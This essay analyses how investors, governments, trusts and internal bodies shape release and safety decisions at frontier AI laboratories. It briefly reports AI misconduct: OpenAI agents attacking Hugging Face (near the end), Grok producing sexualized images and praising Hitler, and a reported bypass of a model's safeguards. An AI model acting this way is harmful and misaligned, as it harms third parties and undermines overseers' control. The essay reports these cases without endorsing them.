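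No fund has publicly said that it persuaded a laboratory to delay a dangerous model. A fund that had done so would have good reason to publicize it, especially if American politicians distrusted its country's motives, so it is fairly likely that no fund has done this. The lack of reports of funds pressing for faster launches is weaker evidence, because both the fund and the laboratory would keep that quiet. Zico Kolter testified that nobody pushed back when OpenAI's safety committee used its authority. His testimony is slight evidence against such pressure at OpenAI, but he may not have heard what investors said to management.

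On this evidence, the funds' power over safety decisions is nominal.

### Could they be responsible shareholders?

Sovereign funds could in principle push for caution, and investing for decades makes this easier for them. MGX also owns parts of three competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it would lose less if only one of them delayed. Suppose it held 1% of each, and a delay cost Anthropic $500 million in profit, $400 million of which went to OpenAI and xAI. MGX would lose $5 million through Anthropic but gain $4 million through the other two, while an investor that owned only Anthropic shares would have no gain to offset its loss. If all three slowed down together, MGX would have no offsetting gain either, so it has less reason to support the kind of slowdown that many safety researchers want most.

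Norway's sovereign fund, the obvious model, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, votes at thousands of companies, and publishes its votes before the meetings. In 2024 it backed a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote, which is unusually high. Even a majority vote would normally have been only advisory in the United States. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold most of the votes, so outside shareholders can embarrass management but cannot outvote the founders.

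Anthropic's founders are in a similar position when they agree. If Norway's fund owned 1.5% of Class A, it would have about 0.75% of the general vote. It could propose that the company publish how often its directors had requested a delay, and a large vote in favor might shame management into doing so. The fund could not use such a proposal to affect a launch planned for next week, since stockholders usually vote on proposals once a year.

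It also matters who controls the fund making a request. Norway's fund answers to an elected parliament and explains its votes. If a fund chaired by the UAE's national security adviser asked for a month's delay because a model was too good at hacking, Anthropic would have to wonder how the fund knew, and whether his government wanted the delay for its own advantage.

A sovereign fund has its best chance to influence safety before it invests, while the laboratory still wants its money. Google's contract shows that an investor can release funding in stages as a company meets targets. A sovereign fund could attach safety conditions in the same way, for instance by paying the second half of its investment only after an independent assessor had published a review of the laboratory's safeguards. The assessor would judge the findings and the fund would see only the published review, so American officials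 would have less reason to object than to a board seat.

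## Would a US government stake give it a say over model releases?

American rules discourage foreign state funds from seeking a say over a laboratory's models, but the rules do not apply to the US government's own investments. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) reports that Washington owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and sees them as bids for control rather than rescues. No government stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has become public. The government's 2025 deals with US Steel and Intel, which are almost opposites, show what it might ask for.

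### One share in US Steel, 433 million in Intel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed the government's approval to buy US Steel, and got it in June 2025 partly by offering a golden share. This is a single preferred share that the government cannot sell and that brings it no money, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath. It lets the government appoint one director, Fortune (2025) reported. Some actions also need the president's consent. Holland and Alper reported the list that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave on social media:

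- reducing or delaying $14 billion of promised investment
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- closing or idling plants before certain dates

The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* reports that the veto power in US Steel's charter belongs to Donald Trump personally while he is president, and passes to federal agencies only when he leaves office. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump chose William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, to exercise it for him. He also put David Shapiro, a lawyer from the same department, on the company's board.

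By then the government had reportedly used the share once. US Steel had planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan in September 2025, reportedly after Lutnick warned its chief executive that Trump would use the golden share. If that account is right, the share was decisive, because the company reversed its decision when the government objected.

The government's stake in Intel gives it far less say. In August 2025 it agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each (Intel, 2025). It also got a conditional right to buy another 5%, but no board seat and no governance or information rights.

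Under the terms that Intel (2025) filed with the stock market regulator, the Commerce Department gave up control over most of its votes. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against any that the board does not recommend, with limited exceptions. After the first year, it can sell its shares only in broadly syndicated offerings, so it cannot pressure managers by threatening to sell the whole block to a rival.

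The Intel deal gives the government no way to stop the company from closing a factory. Shareholders do not normally vote on factory closures, so the government's votes would hardly matter even if it had not promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government can stop US Steel from closing a plant because Nippon Steel agreed that closures, among other decisions, would need the government's consent.

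A golden share in an AI laboratory would need its own list of vetoes, perhaps requiring the government's written consent to release the most dangerous models. Copying US Steel's list too closely could make a laboratory less safe, because those vetoes stop a company from cutting back. The AI equivalent would stop a laboratory from pausing a training run or withdrawing a model without consent. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have needed the president's consent to delay its next training run in November 2026, and a government worried about falling behind China might well have refused.

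The government also had something to trade in both deals. Nippon Steel needed permission for a merger, and Intel got billions of dollars. A laboratory has little reason to give the government a veto over its main product unless it needs something from the government just as badly, such as export licenses for a data center abroad.

### What has Washington proposed?

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) says the returns could pay for a dividend to households. White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. Trump did not say how large the stakes would be, and the early reports did not mention votes or board seats.

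On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) calculated that this would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. The government might take 5% of other developers too. The talks were at an early stage, the plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether officials would also want a golden share. No agreement has become public since.

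Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on June 18 with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would take half of every company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI models above a certain size, AI data centers, the chips inside them or advanced robots.

*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares ways for the government to own parts of AI companies by whether they redistribute AI's economic gains and whether they strengthen public oversight. A plan can do well on one and badly on the other.

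| Arrangement | Share of profits | Votes and board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel golden share | None | One director | Plant closures, investment cuts, moving jobs abroad |
| Intel stake | 9.9% | Votes mostly promised to the board, no seat | None |
| Trump's June idea | Size not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, and as many directors as those votes can elect | None specifically over releases |

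OpenAI's offer would give Americans little money and the government little control over the company. Divided among about 340 million Americans, the $42.6 billion stake is worth about $125 each, and a fund that paid out 5% a year would send each person about $6 annually. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the whole board.

The offer might be worth more to OpenAI than to the public. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Chinese internet companies may accept state shareholders for a similar reason. If the government had told every household to expect a check from OpenAI, it would find it awkward to let the company fail or to fine it heavily.

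### Half of every laboratory

Companies covered by Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would pay the government in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, reducing an investor's 10% stake to 5%. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could start at more than $1,000 a person.

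A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose the government's directors. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. One would need experience with AI, and another would represent public safety or national security. Members could not own any part of an AI company covered by the bill, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

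The directors they chose would be responsible for advancing five goals: public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from lawsuits even if pursuing these goals hurt the company's other shareholders. Unlike other directors of a public benefit corporation, they could vote to hold back a dangerous model without weighing stockholders' returns.

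In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that voting shares and equal representation on each board would let the government block harmful decisions. But half a board can block only decisions that need the board's approval. Suppose the commission chose four of a laboratory's eight directors, and those four want to delay a launch. If the launch needs the board's approval, a tied vote stops it. If management can launch on its own authority, the four would have to win over at least one other director, because it takes a majority to order a delay or to require board approval for every major launch.

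The bill would also weaken the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic already have, apparently unintentionally. It requires each company to give the government shares of each class in exact proportion to those outstanding, whatever the company's charter says. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue the government a second Class T share, to match the one held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust could then elect or remove a director only if the commission agreed, and a tie would normally leave the sitting director in place. The same would happen with the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares.

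This might be an improvement if the commission were more careful than the trustees, but it would be a clear loss if a future president and Senate filled the commission with people who wanted faster releases, because the Trust could no longer replace a reckless director by itself. Sanders could avoid the problem by adding one sentence that exempts special classes of shares from the tax.

Another clause limits what the commission could do about a race between laboratories. It would bar the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of companies in the same market. The clause is meant to stop the government from running a cartel, but if the commission wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all to wait three months before training larger models, any of them could argue that the bill forbids such coordination.

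Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Trump said in June that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, but he did not say the same about control.

### Can an owner regulate itself?

The best argument for a stake with votes is that outside regulation is crude. A regulator can ban a release or allow it, but a director can ask for two more weeks of testing or question a plan months before there is anything to ban. The Nation (2026) makes this case for Sanders's fund, quoting the writer Matt Bruenig on "more fine-tuned control". It argues that this is a better reason for the fund than the money, since annual dividends would probably total tens of billions of dollars, which is small next to the federal budget.

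A public shareholder could also be more open than the bodies that now oversee the laboratories. Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter. By contrast, the public knows that OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays only because the committee's chair had to testify in court. However, the bill would let the commission omit a company's confidential information from its reports on its directors' actions, and that would probably cover a dispute over an unreleased model.

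The Intel deal shows that a stake does not necessarily give the government information about a company, and the government can get information without one. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, it voluntarily let government testers, among others, spend weeks trying to break the model's safeguards. A director with a legal right to see the company's records would matter more at a laboratory that refused such testing.

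The main argument against a stake is that the government would profit from the releases it is supposed to judge. If regulators delayed an OpenAI model by three months and investors responded by cutting the company's value by 2%, or about $17 billion, a government that held only a golden share would lose nothing. A government with 5% of the company would lose about $850 million. With half, it would lose about $8.5 billion, and households would see smaller dividends.

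Defenders of a stake can point out that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in federal tax, more than four times the 5% share that OpenAI offered. Governments also tax cigarettes heavily and still restrict them. These are good reasons to think that a 5% stake alone would not corrupt regulators. They apply less well to a fund worth $7 trillion that pays every voter $1,000 a year, because any politician who slowed the laboratories down would be cutting those payments.

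*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that government ownership is more likely to give companies influence over the government than the reverse. It cites Norway, whose sovereign fund owns large stakes in oil companies. Those stakes, it argues, have not made the companies greener, and the government's dependence on them has held back climate action. It recommends sharing AI's wealth through taxes and treating influence over the companies as a separate goal. But Norway also gets much of its oil money from taxes, so a government that relied on a large AI tax might be just as reluctant to slow the industry down.

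Owning part of only one laboratory creates another conflict of interest. If the government held 5% of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic, an order that took an Anthropic model off the market would probably raise the value of the government's shares. The order might be justified, but Anthropic would have good reason to doubt it. Taking the same percentage of every large developer, as the administration has reportedly considered, would reduce this problem but give the government a financial interest in the whole industry.

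Some critics worry less about lax regulation than about political control. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that a stake would give officials "backdoor remote control" over what models tell people, because they could pressure the companies in private. The risk is real, but a passive 5% stake would add little to the pressure officials can already apply. In 2026 the government used both purchasing and export controls against Anthropic without owning any of its shares. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* calls on Congress to reject stakes and also to stop agencies from using government purchasing, export controls or informal pressure to favor particular companies.

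### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two safety limits, which barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

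In January 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. The company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The ban also covers contractors' work for the Pentagon.

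Hegseth's demand had some merit, because an elected government has a reasonable claim to decide how its army uses a tool, within the law, without asking the supplier. But the law may barely cover a use that has only just become possible, and then a company's refusal could be the only limit. Either way, the government was pressing for fewer restrictions on a model, and anyone who wants it to have more power over laboratories for the sake of safety has to allow for that.

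The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California found that Claude was not a meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 that a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing allowed the exclusion. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized under the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

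On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

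The government therefore used its power as a customer, but that power was not decisive. Anthropic lost military business, yet there is no sign it has given up either limit.

A stake would not necessarily have changed that. If the government had held shares like those it holds in Intel, it would have had to vote with Anthropic's board. A golden share could have let it veto new restrictions on military use, but not remove the two already in the contract. Half the board seats would have been much more useful to Hegseth, because those directors could have pressed the chief executive to change the terms and, with one more vote, dismissed him.

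### An order at 5:21 p.m.

The government had much more success with export controls. On June 12, 2026, a week after Trump talked of making the public a partner in AI companies, his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

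Anthropic said it would not have done this on its own. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it found that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users for this reason would set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

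If the order counts as a safety decision, the government's power was decisive. Management had released the models, still thought it was right to offer them, and withdrew them only because it had to. No trustee, safety committee or shareholder is known to have forced a laboratory to do anything similar. Officials also acted quickly, since they needed no board meeting or vote by other shareholders.

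It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, hackers lost very little, while the people who used Fable to repair software lost a good tool. The government has not published the evidence that would settle this. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

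Anthropic said in the same statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would apply to every laboratory, including those that would never agree to a golden share, and officials would have to give reasons that a company could challenge. The government would also hold no shares that could lose value when it blocked a release.

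## How are safety decisions made at laboratories without such structures?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not overseen by a trust, a nonprofit parent or a government with a golden share. Their own staff and executives decide whether to release a model, and only a court or a government could overrule them from outside. If such structures affect safety decisions, these three companies should handle dangerous models differently from OpenAI and Anthropic.

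### Who approves a release?

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the company's model releases, according to Google (2026). Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if a model reaches a danger threshold, such as giving serious help with cyberattacks, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before the public can use the model. The framework doesn't name this body, but it is presumably the Launch Review forum.

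*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that framework, calls the framework's one-paragraph governance section thin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. If the forum refused a launch that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted, he could probably overrule it. Pichai answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to the two founders who hold most of the shareholder votes.

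Google, like Anthropic, may judge a model by its marginal risk, so the existence of a rival model that is equally dangerous and less protected can count in favor of a release. But Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument, whereas no outsider votes on it at Google.

Meta is much clearer about who decides. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes the chief AI officer responsible for approving releases. A director of alignment and risk supports the officer and runs the assessments, though another passage lets either of them approve a model. Alexandr Wang, who became chief AI officer in 2025, also leads the team that builds the models, so the person who most needs a launch can also approve it. The board oversees regulatory compliance but has no stated vote on releases. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could overrule Wang, and he controls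 most of Meta's shareholder votes.

This is still an improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had criticized Meta because nobody could tell who had the authority to decide. If a Meta model now causes a disaster, investigators will know who was responsible for approving it.

In its June framework, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but doesn't say who makes that judgment. Elon Musk can overrule whoever does, because he controls SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would have about 82.4% of the votes after its stock market listing. He is also its chief executive and chairman, and his special shares let him elect most of the board.

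| Laboratory | Who approves a release | Who could stop it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Management, unless the board steps in | The board, where the Trust elects four of seven directors |
| Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum | Google's chief executive or Alphabet's board |
| Meta | The chief AI officer | Zuckerberg |
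| xAI | Not stated | Musk |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use vague phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. DeepMind instead got an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives.

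Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, was the keenest of its leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. But a board of Google executives could do little to protect DeepMind from Google. It could catch a mistake that nobody at the company wanted to make, but was much less likely to block a launch that Google's leaders had decided they needed.

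In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* argues that the merger compromised independence and left researchers with fewer alternatives. Pressure to release models had also grown. Five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to publish a safety framework. It released the first version in May 2024 and has updated it several times.

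Alphabet used its control over Google DeepMind in August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of the laboratory. Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the restructuring followed model delays and the departure of several prominent people. *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Pichai expected the changes to accelerate the company's AI work. Hassabis had earlier said he would support a pause in frontier development if other companies joined it. There is no sign that he lost the job because of that position, but Alphabet could replace him without asking any outside body.

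An independent DeepMind might have resisted some commercial deadlines, but it would not necessarily have been safer. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control and still did not hear about ChatGPT before its launch. DeepMind would also probably have kept relying on Google for money and computing power, giving Google the kind of leverage Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

### xAI gives up its public benefit status

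Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. That is stricter than Delaware's default, which requires a report to stockholders every two years.

xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The press did not report the change until 2025.

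It is hard to find any safety practice that got worse as a result, because xAI had published no safety framework by then. Its rules came later:

- In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development. It promised an update within three months.
- The update took six months. In that August version, xAI (2025) set numerical limits, but one of them let a model pass if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty.
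- xAI (2025) issued another version on December 31, the day before California's AI safety law took effect.
- The June 2026 version has no numerical limits.

Outside deadlines explain this sequence better than xAI's legal status does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised governments they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit. That summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, and xAI's draft is dated the same day.

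By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The institute had lowered xAI from fourth place to seventh in its rankings since December. But xAI had also lost many employees, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes a March post in which Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". A company going through that much upheaval might have neglected safety whatever its charter required.

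The yearly outside assessment was probably the most useful thing xAI gave up. An assessor in 2025 would have had reason to ask how people were using Grok's image generator, although the assessment could not have stopped a release.

### Why have they held models back?

The clearest safety delay at one of these companies lasted about two weeks. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it held back Deep Think, a mode that spends longer reasoning about hard problems, to allow extra time for safety evaluations before releasing it to subscribers. The delay fits Zico Kolter's description of what OpenAI's safety committee does, but Google did it with no outside committee. Outsiders don't know whether the tests led to any changes.

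Google also restricted access to a model that month under political pressure. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, an open-weight model, had invented a sexual misconduct allegation about her, and Google removed it from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could still use Gemma in other ways.

Governments and regulators put pressure on xAI after people used Grok to produce sexualized images of women and children on X, the social network that xAI owns. The Jerusalem Post reports that the images were especially visible in late 2025 and early 2026, and that in January xAI said it had added measures to block users from making some of them. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February.

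*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about the images. The company also warned investors in the filing that modes with fewer safety filters might attract regulators. Lawsuits and regulators can therefore make even Musk pay for a careless release, but usually only after the people in the images have been harmed.

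Meta's best-documented delay was probably about quality. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* cites a New York Times report that the company had postponed a model code-named Avocado, planned for release in March 2026. Meta had reason to worry about another weak launch. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that the "disastrous" release of Llama 4 in 2025 led Zuckerberg to rebuild the entire AI organization. Nolan's account of delays at Google DeepMind also gives no sign that safety was the cause.

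Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's team, came out on April 8, 2026. Meta published its new framework and the model's safety report the same day, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the model refused 98% of requests on one benchmark related to biological weapons. This was better documentation than some competitors had provided, but outsiders had no chance to object to the framework before Meta released the first model under it.

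Google and xAI have both released major models without safety documentation, and neither withdrew its model while the documentation was missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the launch, and xAI published a model card in August.

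### Laws that ignore who owns the company

California's SB 53 applies to all these companies regardless of ownership. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to TensorFeed, its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. National Law Review describes SB 53 as the first state law to impose broad safety and transparency requirements on advanced AI developers.

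New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires official approval before a release.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while the ones that passed mirror what companies already do. Anthropic wrote that much of its framework under SB 53 reflects practices it had followed for years. A law that mirrors existing practice changes the least at the most careful companies. xAI is a better test of the law's effect, and the date of its December framework suggests that the law at least got the company to meet a deadline.

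xAI committed to less under the law. Each developer writes its own framework and has a reason to leave out names and numbers, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. California would have a fairly simple case if Meta released a model without its chief AI officer's approval, but if xAI released a model that was good at hacking, the state would first have to show that xAI had not really found the risk "acceptable". This incentive could explain the missing limits in xAI's June framework, although the company was also rewriting it to match European rules.

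A threshold based on computing power can also miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Meta claimed that its new methods could produce a model as capable as its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If a company could do the same with a model that had needed 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the new version would need less than 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and fall below California's threshold.

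Companies can also fight transparency laws in court. xAI is in a federal appeals court challenging a different California law, on disclosing training data, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

These laws still reach companies whose founders would never accept a trust or a nonprofit parent. New York could make its law more useful by requiring each framework to name the person who can stop a release. Illinois will go further in 2028, when its law begins to require annual independent audits of large developers.

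### How much can five companies prove?

The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 seem at first to favor special structures:

| Laboratory | Special structure | Overall | Governance | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | No | C | C- | C+ |
| Meta | No | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | No | F | F | D- |

The governance column is poor evidence, because the experts considered a company's structure when they assigned those grades. Risk assessment is a fairer comparison, since it covers the tests that companies run, and Google DeepMind ties with both OpenAI and Anthropic on it. The experts also saw evidence only up to June 3, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

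Companies with and without special structures have also broken promises. The same index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause and moved away from earlier bans on military use. Only two of the four have special structures. Competition seems to have pushed them all in the same direction.

Even a clear gap in the grades would be hard to interpret, because founders' fear of advanced AI could explain both a laboratory's caution and its special structure. Google DeepMind helps test this, because its founders shared many of these fears but did not get the structure they wanted. It resembles OpenAI more than xAI, which suggests that the founders' attitudes may matter more than the legal form. But one laboratory can't settle the question, and Google also has far more money and experience with regulators than xAI.

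Comparing known delays is also biased toward the companies that have had to disclose the most. The OpenAI committee's two formal requests for a delay became public only through sworn testimony. Nobody has questioned the members of Google's Launch Review forum under oath, and they may have delayed more models than OpenAI's committee has.
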